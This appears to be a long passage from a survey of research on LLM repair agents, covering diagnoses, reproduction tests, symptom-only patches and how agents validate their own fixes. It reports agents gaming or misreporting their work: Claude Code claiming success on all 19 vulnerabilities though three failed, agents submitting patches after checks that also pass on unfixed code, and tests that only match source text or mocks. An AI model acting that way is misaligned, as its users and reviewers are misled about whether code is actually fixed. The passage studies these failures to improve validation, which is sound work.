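Several repair systems write the diagnosis as a separate document, but many use it only to guide the repair. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compares designs for fixing security holes. In one design, a root-cause agent reads the crash log, the relevant code and the change that introduced the hole. It then reports which assumption of the code the crash violated, which input the program shouldn't have trusted and where a check belongs. Another agent turns this report into a repair strategy, and a third writes the patch.

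In this design, a validation agent checks a patch by rebuilding the program, rerunning the crash inputs that came with the task, and running the project's functional tests. The design does not turn the diagnosis into a test. A test derived from the diagnosis could send a different malformed value through the same unguarded input, which would help expose a patch that blocks only the supplied value.

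Xu and colleagues tried the designs on 19 Java vulnerabilities from a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. With GPT-5, the design with the root-cause agent fixed 13 and a single agent fixed 12. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, they fixed 8 and 13 respectively. Claude Code with the same Claude model did best, fixing 16. The designs differ in many other ways and 19 cases are few, so the results don't measure the value of the root-cause agent, but they suggest that adding one doesn't guarantee better patches. Claude Code reported success on all 19, and the researchers found its three failures only when they ran the full tests themselves.

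A diagnosis can also come from measurements of the running program. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (Smytzek, Eberlein et al., 2026) presents FORECAST, which compares passing and failing tests without using a language model. It records details of each run, such as which conditions hold, which functions call each other and where the program uses a stored value. It looks for the detail that best separates passing from failing runs at each function that both reach. It then adds up to ten of these details to the issue, in execution order.

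To score a detail, FORECAST uses the Matthews correlation coefficient:

```
MCC = (tp·tn − fp·fn) / √((tp + fp)(tp + fn)(tn + fp)(tn + fn))
```

Here tp is the number of observations from failing runs with the detail, and fn is the number without it. For passing runs, the corresponding numbers are fp and tn. A score of 1 means the detail is present in every observation from a failing run and in none from a passing run. An observation is roughly one call of the function, with at most two per run.

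The detail "the function finds the date in the cache" can be scored on test B and three passing tests that each format a single date. It is present in one of the two calls in test B and in none of the three passing calls, so its score is (1·3 − 0·1)/√(1·2·3·4), or about 0.61, just above FORECAST's usual cutoff of 0.6. Adding a passing test that formats the same date twice in English lowers the score to (1·4 − 1·1)/√(2·2·5·5), or 0.30, because that test's second call also finds the date in the cache, as it should. The cache hit is part of the mechanism but isn't the fault, and its score depends on which other tests exist.

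Smytzek and colleagues verify that each detail separates the runs, but they don't claim that one detail causes the next. They write that testing whether removing a supposed cause would prevent the failure would require altering the program's state, which FORECAST doesn't do.

The team ran five repair agents, each with two models, on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, with and without the diagnosis. Across the five agents, the diagnosis raised the share of resolved issues from 48.5 to 70.9 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 31.2 to 56.1 percent with Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. All ten combinations of agent and model improved significantly.

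These averages include two agents, RepairAgent and AutoCodeRover, that could run the official tests while they worked. RepairAgent with Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest gain, from 44.3 to 89.3 percent. Without these two agents, the overall shares rose from 46.1 to 65.0 percent and from 31.7 to 53.2 percent.

The researchers also replaced the diagnosis with other information for Qwen3.5 in mini-SWE-agent, a very simple agent that works through shell commands:

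| Information added to the issue | Issues resolved, of 300 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (mean of three runs) | 118.0 |
| Diagnosis of another issue in the same project | 119 |
| Only the locations from the correct diagnosis | 125 |
| Correct diagnosis in random order | 150 |
| The failing official tests and their output | 150 |
| Correct diagnosis (mean of three runs) | 198.3 |
| Correct diagnosis and the failing tests with their output | 234 |

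The content and order of the diagnosis matter, since a list of places to look helped very little. But a diagnosis can be useful without containing the root cause. Smytzek and colleagues inspected the diagnoses for two samples of 50 resolved issues, and about half contained no detail near the fault. The agents apparently benefited from learning what the failing test did and where it diverged from the passing ones. So a successful patch isn't good evidence that the diagnosis behind it was true. The team also didn't test diagnoses that concern the right bug but are misleading, which is the more dangerous case for anyone who relies on an agent's explanation.

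FORECAST needs a failing test before it can produce a diagnosis, and in the experiments it used the official tests. A test written from that diagnosis would depend heavily on the original test, and would add something only if it varied the trigger or checked a different place.

### Diagnoses that become tests

When an issue is vague, iCAT-agent's exploring agent gives its diagnosis to both the test-writing and patch-writing agents, in a summary that contains possible fault locations and the call chains that lead to them. The test writer starts before it has any contact with the patch writer, so its first tests can't copy details of the patch. A mistake in the summary can still mislead both agents.

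Issue2Test, by Nashid and colleagues, links cause and test more directly by giving each suspected cause its own test prompt. In their worked example, the third suspected cause was correct and led to the test that reproduced the issue. If the program had used only the first, it might have missed the bug. However, the model guesses these causes from the issue description, before it has studied the code in any detail.

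*ReProAgent* (2026) presents a fuller version of the idea. The system first produces a root-cause report, a list of suspicious locations and a plan for the test. A model then uses all three, along with the issue, to write a single test that should run the suspicious code under the conditions that trigger the problem. A review checks the test's trigger and assertions against the issue and confirms that the failure doesn't come from something incidental, such as a syntax error or a missing package. This is close to the procedure described above, except that the test generator makes its own diagnosis. Checking a repair agent's explanation would require replacing that diagnosis with the repair agent's.

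The system would also need to record the test's first result and go back to the diagnosis before changing the test. If the test passes on the original code, ReProAgent's model has to revise it, and iCAT-agent's test writer likewise continues until something fails. That is reasonable when the aim is to reproduce the bug, but when the aim is to check a diagnosis, a pass can show that the diagnosis is wrong. Test E passes on the original code because the page already supplies the right locale. An agent required to produce a failing test might revise E until it became test A or B, and nobody would learn that the explanation was wrong.

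The repair results above don't show whether a diagnosis leads to better tests than the issue alone. Agentless generates its reproduction tests from the issue, so in the FORECAST experiment the added diagnosis reached those tests too. With Claude Haiku 4.5, Agentless went from 87 to 170 resolved issues, but the diagnosis also guided how it searched for the fault and wrote patches. Smytzek and colleagues say that the diagnosis may have improved the tests, but they didn't measure this separately. iCAT-agent's gains can't be credited to better tests alone either, because the summary goes to both the test writer and the patch writer.

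A direct comparison would have one model write tests for the same bugs with and without a diagnosis, including some false diagnoses. It would measure how many bugs each set of tests reproduces and how many wrong patches it rejects. A correct diagnosis should help most with bugs like the date bug, where the report omits the trigger. A false one could lead to a test that runs but is unrelated to the reported bug.

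## What a passing test shows about the mechanism

How much a passing test shows depends on which other versions of the code would also pass. For the date bug, the versions to try are the original code and the three patches.

### Five tests on four versions of the code

| Test | Original code | Symptom patch | Corrected key | Cache removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: report page in two languages | fail | pass | pass | pass |
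| B: `format_date` in two locales | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| C: key has date and locale | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| D: page empties the cache | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| E: page passes "en" | pass | pass | pass | pass |

With the cache removed, tests C and D fail because they refer to a variable that no longer exists.

Test A accepts the symptom patch. Only test B rejects it and also accepts both correct patches.

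Test C rejects a correct patch, the one that removes the cache. Correct fixes that differ from the one the test's author had in mind aren't rare. Wu and colleagues cite an analysis of 177 correct patches in which 45 differed from the developers' own code, and some of those 45 changed a different place in the program.

Test D passes only with the symptom patch. If one agent wrote both the test and the patch, it would see the test fail before the patch and pass after it, as expected. Anyone who later replaced the symptom patch with a proper fix would see the test fail and might conclude that the proper fix was wrong.

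Test E passes on the original code and every patch, so it can't help anyone choose a patch. It was useful earlier, because passing on the original code refuted the diagnosis it was derived from.

### Did the behaviour change?

If test A fails on the original code and passes after the patch, and nothing else differs between the two runs, a reviewer can usually conclude that the patch changed what the English user sees on that page. Test B alone can't establish this, because it doesn't check the page.

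But the behaviour can change without becoming correct. Security repair offers the clearest numbers, because its usual test only asks whether an input that used to crash the program still does. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected 112 old bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. For each one they had a crashing input, the project's existing tests, and the test that the developers added when they fixed the bug. Then they ran the same agent with three Claude models:

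| Model | Stops the crash | Passes the developer's test | Crash-stopping patches that fail the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

Even with the strongest of the three models, about one in three patches that stopped the crash failed the test written by the code's maintainers. The projects' existing tests were little help in finding these patches, since at least 94.6 percent of each model's patches passed them.

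One of the bugs was in `range()`, a PHP function that returns a list of values between two endpoints. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed because the function wrongly treated its arguments as text. The developers corrected the check that sorts arguments by type. Le and colleagues compare this with a more defensive patch, which checks the types just before the unsafe step and throws an error if either argument isn't text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But `range(9.9, '0')` is a legal call, and PHP should convert the text to a number and return a list. The defensive patch throws an error instead, so it fails the developer's test.

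This example also shows why the last column shouldn't be read as a count of symptom patches. A patch can fail the developer's test because the fault remains, because the patch broke valid behavior, or because the test requires a detail specific to the developer's own fix. Le and colleagues write that models are getting better at suppressing symptoms. Many of these patches probably do suppress symptoms, but the test result alone doesn't establish that for any one of them.

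Showing the agent the crash test widened the gap between stopping the crash and passing the developer's test. Le and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.0 a short, readable program that triggered the crash for each of the 62 Go bugs. The share of bugs where the patch stopped the crash rose from 69.4 to 95.2 percent, while the share where it passed the developer's test rose only from 41.9 to 48.4 percent.

### Did the patch remove the mechanism?

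Test B is better evidence here than test A, because it calls the faulty function without the page around it. It still tries only one date and one pair of languages. Suppose an agent writes this:

```python
def format_date(date, locale):
    if locale == "en":
        return write_out(date, locale)
    if date not in cache:
        cache[date] = write_out(date, locale)
    return cache[date]
```

The patch makes English users bypass the cache, which fixes the reported case, so tests A and B both pass. The mechanism that caused the bug is unchanged, so a German user who opens the page after a French user still reads "14 mars 2026".

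Tests with more languages would catch this version, and a later section covers how to measure the value of such additions. No number of passing tests covers every sequence of calls, but an argument about the code can. If the key contains the locale, an entry stored for one locale can't match a request for another. A reviewer can check that argument in a minute for a three-line function, but in a larger program it gets harder to check, and people start to rely on the tests instead.

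An experiment with simulated robots illustrates what a broad set of behavioural tests can miss. In *RoboDx*, Dan (2026) planted known faults in correct navigation software and asked agents to repair it. A repair counted as verified only if it passed unit tests, 21 simulated missions that the agent never saw, and a check that the robot's path stayed the same when the world was shifted and rotated. In one task, the software steered the robot back to its route too weakly and lacked a cap that slows the robot in turns. The weak steering alone made 6 of the 21 missions fail, the missing cap alone made none fail, and both faults together made 16 fail. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired only the steering, and its repair passed every check although the cap was still missing.

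On 50 tasks with two planted faults, 49 of the model's repairs were verified, but only 17 of them removed both faults. None of the faults it left behind made any hidden mission fail by itself.

That result is less bad than it sounds, because 18 of the 32 faults left in place were numerical settings whose correct values weren't in the documentation, so the agent had little chance of restoring them. The prompt also asked for minimal fixes. Where the documentation did give the correct form of every such hidden fault, the model removed both faults in 14 of 19 verified repairs. The faults were also planted in a simulator. Even so, the result is evidence against treating a pass as proof that the fault is gone. The missing speed cap and the date-only cache key left after the symptom patch are both harmless until something else changes, such as a weaker steering value for the first or a nightly job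 that sends e-mails in two languages for the second.

### A partial patch in Django

The same thing happens with real bugs. *SWE-Doctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Django issue, numbered 13512 in its benchmark. Django's admin pages showed Chinese text in a JSON field (a field that stores structured data as text) as escape codes such as `\u4e2d` instead of readable characters. Django prepared the text with `json.dumps`, a standard Python function that escapes such characters by default. Two parts of Django used that default, one that fills the editable form and one that shows the field on a read-only page.

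The generator e-Otter++ wrote a test that rendered the form field and checked that the output contained the Chinese characters. The test was valid, since it failed on the original code and passed with the reference patch. An agent then worked until the test passed. It submitted a patch that corrected the call for the form, but the read-only page still showed escape codes.

The diagnosis that `json.dumps` escapes these characters by default was correct, and the form's behaviour had changed in the right way. Only the claim that the patch had removed the mechanism was false.

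For the date bug, moving the test from the page down to `format_date` covered every caller. That wouldn't have worked in Django, because `json.dumps` behaves as documented and the mistake is in each caller. Someone has to find both callers and test each one.

Guo and colleagues found this case while asking whether better reproduction tests lead to better patches. They ran mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.4 on 100 randomly chosen issues from SWE-bench Verified. The agent normally writes its own reproduction test, edits the code and runs the test again. In three other versions, a test from e-Otter++, Issue2Test or AssertFlip replaced the agent's own. The agent resolved 74 issues with its own tests, and 71, 71 and 73 with the replacements.

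The researchers split the issues by whether the generated test was fail-to-pass or fail-to-fail with the reference patch. The plain agent's figures in this table are for the same issues:

| Test generator | Fail-to-pass tests | Resolved with them | Plain agent | Fail-to-fail tests | Resolved with them | Plain agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-Otter++ | 50 | 34 | 35 | 50 | 37 | 39 |
| Issue2Test | 42 | 33 | 33 | 58 | 38 | 41 |
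| AssertFlip | 70 | 56 | 54 | 30 | 17 | 20 |

As expected, fail-to-fail tests did some harm, since an agent that tries to pass one is working towards the wrong behaviour. The fail-to-pass result is more interesting because those tests had reproduced the bug by the usual standard, yet they made almost no difference. When the researchers read the cases that only the plain agent had resolved, they repeatedly found the Django pattern, in which the issue had several requirements, the test covered one, and the agent stopped when that test passed.

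Differences of one to three issues in a hundred could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that the specialised tests made the agent worse. The baseline agent was also already writing tests, so the result isn't evidence against reproduction tests in general. The study does show that good scores on a test benchmark didn't lead to better patches.

### One test per requirement, and a debugger

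The researchers' remedy is SWE-Doctor, a repair system that uses the tests to observe the bug as it happens. The agent that writes the patch doesn't have to make them pass.

In the first stage, a model lists the requirements in the issue, meaning each observable behaviour that a correct patch should produce. It isn't supposed to add its own. For each requirement, it looks for the relevant files and functions, writes a test, runs it on the original code and revises the test until it fails for the intended reason. The system throws out tests that fail before they reach the relevant code, for example because a package is missing.

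In the second stage, an agent runs each remaining test under a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and shows the values of its variables. The agent works backwards from the failure and fills in a diagnosis record. The record contains the suspected location of the fault, the visible failure, the path from one to the other, the runtime values the agent saw, other code that a change might affect, and a suggested direction for the fix. If the agent names a cause before observing the running program, the system rejects the answer and makes the agent observe the program first.

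In the third stage, mini-SWE-agent uses the requirements and the diagnosis records to write the patch. If they point to different places in the code, the agent has to compare them and decide. The prompt also includes an instruction to reread the requirements before submitting and check that the patch addresses each one, but no program enforces this check, just as none enforces the reproduction step in Linglong's debugger.

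Guo and colleagues tested SWE-Doctor with five models on 436 bugs from SWE-bench Verified and 107 Python bugs from SWE-bench Pro. On Verified, it resolved 75.7 percent on average, against 73.7 percent for mini-SWE-agent and 71.8 percent for live-SWE-agent, which builds its own tools as it works. On the harder Pro set, SWE-Doctor averaged 59.4 percent, mini-SWE-agent 50.5 percent and live-SWE-agent 51.4 percent. SWE-Doctor came first in all ten combinations of model and benchmark, though with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Pro it led by only one percentage point. It cost $0.43 per issue on Verified, nearly twice as much as mini-SWE-agent, and $0.64 on Pro, where mini-SWE-agent cost $0.52.

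The researchers removed or replaced one part of the system at a time on 50 Pro issues with GPT-5.4-mini. The full system resolved 28 issues. It resolved 23 or 24 when tests from one of the three specialised generators replaced the tests per requirement, depending on the generator. It resolved 24 without the debugging stage, when the tests went straight to the patch writer. Mini-SWE-agent resolved 22 and live-SWE-agent resolved 20.

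The researchers also conclude that the tests-per-requirement stage helps when the generated tests are fail-to-pass, and that the debugging stage helps when they are fail-to-fail. The claim about debugging has some support. On the issues with fail-to-fail tests, debugging raised the share resolved from 40.6 to 53.1 percent, which works out to 17 issues instead of 13. The claim about tests per requirement has very little support, because the rise from 53.3 to 60.0 percent on the issues with fail-to-pass tests works out to 9 issues out of 15 instead of 8.

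The overall advantage looks more reliable. In five runs on 50 Pro issues, SWE-Doctor resolved 54.0 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, while the plain agent resolved 42.4 percent. SWE-Doctor resolved the same 40 percent of the issues in all five runs, compared with 24 percent for each of the other agents. On 50 Go issues, it resolved 18 and the other two agents resolved 16 and 15, a difference too small to mean much.

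The gain on fail-to-fail issues is the most useful result for checking a diagnosis. A test with a wrong expectation can still run the faulty code, and an agent that watches the run can learn something from it even though the pass or fail result is useless. But Guo and colleagues measured how many issues the system resolved, not how often its diagnosis records were true. The rule that the agent must look at the running program prevents guesses from the issue text alone, but the agent can still misread what it saw.

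### Was the diagnosis true?

A failure before the patch and a pass after it are often not strong evidence for a diagnosis, because another diagnosis predicts the same two results.

Suppose a second agent looks at the date bug and blames `write_out`, the function that formats the date. It claims that `write_out` keeps the language of its first request until the program restarts. This diagnosis is false, but it also predicts that test B will fail on the original code. Suppose the patch then adds the locale to the cache key and, to be safe, also resets the language before each date. Both diagnoses predict that test B will pass after this patch, so when it passes, the result doesn't show which diagnosis is right.

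Some quick experiments on the original code would settle it:

| Experiment | Prediction if the key omits the locale | Prediction if the language is stuck | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, then English, both for 14 March | French text | French text | French text |
| French for 13 March, then English for 14 March | English text | French text | English text |
| French, then English, both for 14 March, with the cache emptied in between | English text | French text | English text |

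Test B, in the top row, can't distinguish between the two diagnoses. Changing the first date to 13 March can, because the diagnoses then predict different text. Emptying the cache is an intervention that changes only the suspected cause. It wouldn't help if the language were stuck in `write_out`.

Emptying the cache shows only that stored text is involved, however, because doing so would also help if the key were correct and the function had stored the wrong text under it. To test the claim about the key, somebody has to change only the key. The one-line patch does that, so a pass after it is better evidence for the diagnosis than a pass after the patch that also resets the language. The smaller patch is also easier to review.

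Johnson, Brun and Meliou (2018) built a debugging method on this idea in *Causal Testing*. They start from the principle that one thing causes another if changing only the first changes the second. Ideally, then, a failing test should be paired with a passing test that differs from it in only one respect.

Their example is a map service that gives wrong directions from New York to an address on René Lévesque Boulevard in Montreal. A developer could blame the accented letters, the length of the route, the mix of a city and a street address, or roadworks on a bridge near New York. All of these fit the bug report. But directions from Vancouver to the same Montreal address are correct, which counts against the first three explanations. Directions from Boston to Montreal are wrong, although that route doesn't require crossing the bridge. Only the failing routes cross the border between the United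 States and Canada. The developer can also see that a failing run calls a function that converts distances to metric units, while a very similar passing run doesn't.

The conversion is now a good candidate for the cause, but it isn't confirmed. Smytzek and colleagues point out that a difference between failing and passing runs can be a consequence of the fault instead of its origin.

Johnson and colleagues wrote a tool, Holmes, that searches for such partners by making small changes to a failing test's input. They asked 37 developers to explain real bugs with and without it. The developers named the right cause in 96 of 112 cases (86%) with Holmes and 88 of 110 (80%) without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). The team also reviewed 330 bugs from Defects4J and could judge the method on 139 of them. They thought it could produce pairs for 99 of these and that the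 pairs would help explain 76.

Holmes keeps the expected result fixed while it changes the input, which can mislead. If it changed the second call in test B from English to French and still expected English text, a correct program would fail. Small input changes don't guarantee a useful pair, either. Test B fails when the first call is in French and passes when it's in English. The two versions differ in one word, but both the missing-locale and the stuck-language diagnoses predict this result. Finding a useful pair requires starting from the rival explanations and looking for a change for which they predict different results.

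Andreas Zeller, one of the researchers behind FORECAST, proposed a routine for this that he named scientific debugging. The developer logs a hypothesis about the bug, a prediction that follows from it, an experiment, the observed result and a conclusion. In *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (Kang, Yoo and colleagues, 2023), a language model keeps the log. The model can ask the paper's system, AutoSD, to pause the program and print a value, or to make a trial edit and rerun the failing test. AutoSD runs the experiment and returns the result, and the model marks its hypothesis as supported, rejected or undecided. The process repeats for up to three rounds.

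When the model saw real results from its experiments, its solutions were 12.4 percentage points more likely to pass the tests if it announced that it had finished debugging than if it didn't. When Kang and colleagues had it imagine the results instead, solutions with that announcement were 11 points less likely to pass. The announcement was a weaker sign of correctness than of passing the tests. Among bugs with a passing patch, 89 percent had a correct one if the model had declared itself finished, and 82 percent if it hadn't.

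AutoSD's trial edits have the same weakness as the before-and-after check. In the worked example, the model makes an edit, the failing test passes, and the model marks the debugging as finished. This shows that the edit is enough to make the test pass, but emptying the cache before each page would also be enough for test A. A better experiment would print a value at a point where two hypotheses predict different values. AutoSD can run such an experiment, but its prompt specifies one hypothesis at a time and doesn't require a rival.

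Two diagnoses can also describe the same mechanism but disagree about where to fix it. One agent may say that the cache key omits the locale, and another that the function shouldn't have a cache. Because the mechanism is the same, no test of the original code will distinguish these diagnoses. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in software that runs across several machines, audited 20 diagnoses by GPT-5.4 that had missed the faulty code entirely. Four had the mechanism right but blamed a different point in it, and the other 16 were wrong or incomplete.

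### Fixing a system without understanding it

An agent can make a failure go away without diagnosing it correctly. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman et al., 2026) measured this in simulated gene networks, where the true fault was known. Each network had 20 invented genes and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The agent ran experiments, named the fault, and proposed a treatment. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each restored all 20 medium-difficulty networks to health, but Opus named the right fault in 55 percent of them and Sonnet in 35 percent. Changing a gene further down the chain often made up for the fault, much as emptying the cache makes up for a bad cache key.

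The study used gene networks, which may offer more ways to compensate than most programs do. It is still useful because the researchers could simulate every possible experiment, including those the agents never ran. They called an experiment discriminating if its outcome would differ between the true fault and another fault that also fitted the initial symptoms. In networks where such experiments existed, the agents ran at least one in 91 percent of sessions but named the right fault in only 30 percent of those sessions, so they usually had the evidence and didn't use it.

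Gogleva and colleagues then gave the models complete experiment logs and two candidate faults. The models chose the correct fault in 88 to 100 percent of cases when the log also listed the result each fault would produce in every experiment. When they had to work out those results themselves, their accuracy fell to between 51 and 74 percent.

Dan found the same weakness in a separate task, where agents had to pick the cause of a robot's behaviour from a list without seeing the code. Given the same measurements, four models were right on 27 to 38 of 94 tasks. When they also got the simulator's output for every candidate cause, they were right on 89 to 94. The added output reduced the task to matching, so the high scores aren't impressive in themselves. But letting the models write their own predictions first made no detectable difference, with Opus 5.5 going from 38 to 40. The low scores may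 partly reflect the prompt, which didn't mention that a robot could have two faults at once.

In the example with the missing speed cap, Opus 5.5 measured the robot's top speed on a long straight, found it normal, and ruled out the missing cap. But another line of code also limits the final speed, so the measurement would have been the same with or without the cap and was not evidence against a missing cap.

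Both studies suggest that agents are unreliable at saying what a rival diagnosis predicts. For ordinary software, a developer can often find out by running code. To see what the stuck-language diagnosis predicts, a developer can take a copy of the program with a working cache key, add the stuck-language fault to `write_out`, and run tests A to E on it.

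## Tests that pass without testing the bug

A test can help decide between diagnoses only if its result depends on the bug. Agents often write tests that don't meet this condition. Such a test may run cleanly, mention the right function and even repeat the steps in the diagnosis, but still pass when the bug is present.

### Five empty tests

The tests below continue the series for the date bug, and each again starts with an empty cache.

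```python
def test_f_returns_text():
    assert isinstance(format_date(date(2026, 3, 14), "en"), str)

def test_g_page_with_mock(monkeypatch):
    monkeypatch.setattr(reports, "format_date", lambda d, loc: "14 March 2026")
    assert "14 March 2026" in render_report(report, english_user)

def test_h_two_languages():
    format_date(date(2026, 3, 14), "fr")
    format_date(date(2026, 3, 14), "en")

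def test_i_source_has_key():
    source = inspect.getsource(format_date)
    assert "cache[(date, locale)]" in source

def test_j_key_helper():
    from reports import make_key
    assert make_key(date(2026, 3, 14), "fr") != make_key(date(2026, 3, 14), "en")
```

Test F checks that the function returns text, but it also returned text before the patch, sometimes in the wrong language. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives almost the same example, in which an agent fixes a locale bug in a date-formatting routine and then confirms that the output is a string.

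Like Test E, Test G uses a mock, a stand-in for part of the program. The mock always returns "14 March 2026", and the test then looks for that text on the page. The real `format_date` never runs, so the test can't detect a bug in it. For the date bug, this test is tautological, meaning that the way it is written determines the result, whether or not the bug is present.

Test H makes a French call and then an English one for the same date, exactly as the diagnosis describes. But it has no assertion, so it fails only if one of the calls crashes. Adding a trivial assertion, such as checking that the second result isn't `None`, wouldn't improve it.

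Test I searches the text of the function's source code for the key that the diagnosis calls for, without running the function.

Test J imports `make_key`, a helper function that the agent's patch adds. The original code lacks this function, so the import fails and so does the test. With the patch, the import works and the assertion checks the helper, but the test never calls `format_date`.

### What the fail-to-pass rule catches

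Suppose an agent submits this patch:

```python
def make_key(date, locale):
    return (date, locale)

def format_date(date, locale):
    # results are stored in cache[(date, locale)]
    if date not in cache:
        cache[date] = write_out(date, locale)
    return cache[date]
```

The patch adds a helper that nothing uses and a comment that isn't true. English users still get French dates.

| Test | Original code | Patch that fixes nothing | Corrected key | Cache removed |
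|---|---|---|---|---|
| F: returns text | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| G: mock supplies the answer | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| H: no assertion | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| I: source contains the key | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| J: imports the new helper | fail | pass | fail | fail |

The fail-to-pass rule rejects tests F, G and H because they pass on the original code. It accepts I and J, which detect real differences between the two versions, but only in the program's text or its list of function names. Such differences don't have to affect what users see.

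Running the tests on a reference patch would expose test J unless the developer added a helper with the same name, but it wouldn't expose test I if the developer wrote the key the same way. Both tests also reject the correct patch that removes the cache. Test I would even reject `cache[date, locale]`, which means the same thing in Python.

Some published collections contain tests that match source text. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took 226 of the vulnerabilities in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* from CVE-Factory, which supplies ready-made tests for each one. Five security experts judged those tests unfit for grading. Many searched the patched file for a keyword or an error message, and some never loaded the project. Adding a single comment line made one set of tests pass. The team rewrote the tests so that each security test attacks the running program and checks what happens.

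They also added a control that takes every line added by the reference patch and inserts it into the vulnerable code as a comment. The program behaves as before, but its text now contains the whole fix, so a security test that passes must be matching text. The same control would work well for agents' tests, using the agent's patch and the original code. Test I would pass, showing that it only matches text, while test B would still fail.

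The import problem can affect official tests too. *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes a task in which the reference patch added a function named `to_bool` and the developers' tests imported it by that name. On the original code, the import error stopped the test program before it ran any tests. With the reference patch, all 21 tests passed. These tests are patch-specific, because a correct patch that gave the function another name would fail with the same import error.

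An import like this is fair if the issue asks for a function with that name, as a feature request might. For an ordinary bug, the import error in the log shows that a test like J depends on the helper, and rewriting the test to call `format_date` would remove that dependence.

### Mocks that get past the rule

Running a test on the original code exposes the simplest misuse of mocks. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, examined five runs in which an agent had checked its patch with a script that replaced part of the relevant code with a stand-in. All five scripts passed on the original code, the agent's patch and the reference patch. All five agents' patches failed tests of the real code. Two of the agents had chosen to submit their patches after their scripts passed, and the other three ran out of budget. The five cases came from a search of 2,283 patches for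 suspicious code patterns, so they don't show how common the problem is.

A test that uses a mock can also mislead even when it meets the fail-to-pass standard with the reference patch. Gao's example is an official Django test for an issue with a wrapper around an output stream. Calling the wrapper's `flush()` should have made the underlying stream send any waiting text immediately, but the call never reached the stream. The test replaces the stream with a mock that records calls. It writes some text, calls `flush()`, writes more text, and asserts that the mock's flush method was called at some point.

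The model Qwen3-Coder-30B changed `write()` so that every write flushed the stream, but did not fix `flush()`. The two writes produced the recorded calls, so the assertion held. The test had failed on the original code and passed with both the reference patch and this wrong one.

Gao then cleared the mock's record after a write and called `flush()` alone. Qwen's patch failed this version of the test, while the reference patch and a patch by another model, Devstral, passed. Qwen's patch also introduced a crash on output objects that can write but can't flush.

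The original test was even weaker than this suggests. It still passed when Gao deleted the call to `flush()` from the reference patch, apparently because Python flushes the stream when it disposes of the wrapper. This is only one issue, but Django's own developers wrote the test, and it failed before the patch and passed after it, as benchmarks require.

### Replaying an agent's own checks

Xu and Wu measured how often the checks that agents run would also have passed on the original code. They used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol on 110 tasks from 64 projects. Half the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and half from SWE-rebench, whose issues are newer than the model's training data. The agent attempted each task twice under each of three conditions, and 643 of the 660 planned runs finished.

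Their program recorded each command the agent used to check its work after first editing the project's code, including runs of the project's existing tests and of the agent's own scripts. For each check, the program saved the files as they were at that moment and separated the agent's tests from its changes to the code under repair. It then reran the check on the original code, the agent's patch as it stood at that point, and the reference patch.

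A replay must run the agent's test on the original code, without any part of the agent's fix. If the test imports a function that exists only in the fix, as test J does, the replay ends in an import error. Xu and Wu classify such a check as not comparable, so it doesn't count as having detected the bug.

They give every check one of seven evidence roles:

| Evidence role | Original code | Agent's patch | Reference patch | Checks |
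|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-aligned | fail | pass | pass | 1,007 |
| Candidate-specific | fail | pass | fail | 370 |
| Regression-only | pass | pass | pass | 1,141 |
| Misleading | pass | pass | fail | 30 |
| Diagnostic negative | any | fail | any | 797 |
| Not comparable | no usable result on at least one of the two | pass | no usable result on at least one of the two | 370 |
| Flaky | any | pass, then fail when repeated | any | 15 |

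"Gold" means the reference patch. The first four roles contain the 2,548 comparable passing checks, which the agent could have taken as support for its patch. Of these, 46.0 percent were regression-only or misleading. These checks passed on the original code, so they couldn't distinguish it from the repaired version.

That figure doesn't mean that nearly half of the checks were bad tests. Running a project's existing tests to see whether a patch has broken something is good practice, and a careful programmer would also get many regression-only results. They become a problem when the agent has no other kind of result. In 23.8 percent of the runs without added messages, the agent submitted a patch after at least one comparable passing check, but none of those checks had failed on the original code. Xu and Wu call this evidence-inadequate closure. In 72.9 percent of all the runs without added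 messages, the agent ran at least one check that failed on the original code and passed with its patch.

Even those checks can be poor. Of the 1,377 that failed on the original code and passed with the agent's patch, 26.9 percent failed on the reference patch. Test D, which accepts only the symptom patch, would be in this group, and so would test C if the developer's fix had removed the cache. A team with a new bug report can't identify these checks, which probably makes this the most worrying number in the study for them.

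The evidence roles helped somewhat in predicting success. Xu and Wu built one statistical model from general facts about each task and another that also used the roles, then tested both on projects left out of the fitting. They scored each model on how well it ranked successful runs above unsuccessful ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model without the roles scored 0.521, and the one with them scored 0.694. This is a correlation, and it may arise because some bugs are easier both to fix and to test.

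### Telling the agent what its test missed

Replaying a check on the original code doesn't require a reference patch, so a program can do it while the agent works. Xu and Wu tested whether agents use the result. In the baseline condition, the agent received no messages. In the second, after each new passing check, it received a generic reminder that the check might cover only part of the issue, along with a request to consider whether the check was sensitive to the reported behaviour.

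In the third condition, the program replayed the check on the original code and reported the result in a message of similar length and tone. If the check had also passed on the original code, the message said that it didn't distinguish the two versions. If it had failed, the message said that it did distinguish them, but cautioned that one check doesn't establish correctness. Another message was used when the replay gave no usable result. The reminder condition matters because any message might make an agent more careful.

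| Share of runs | No message | Generic reminder | Replay result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate closure | 23.8% | 21.4% | 13.6% |
| At least one check that failed on the original code | 72.9% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
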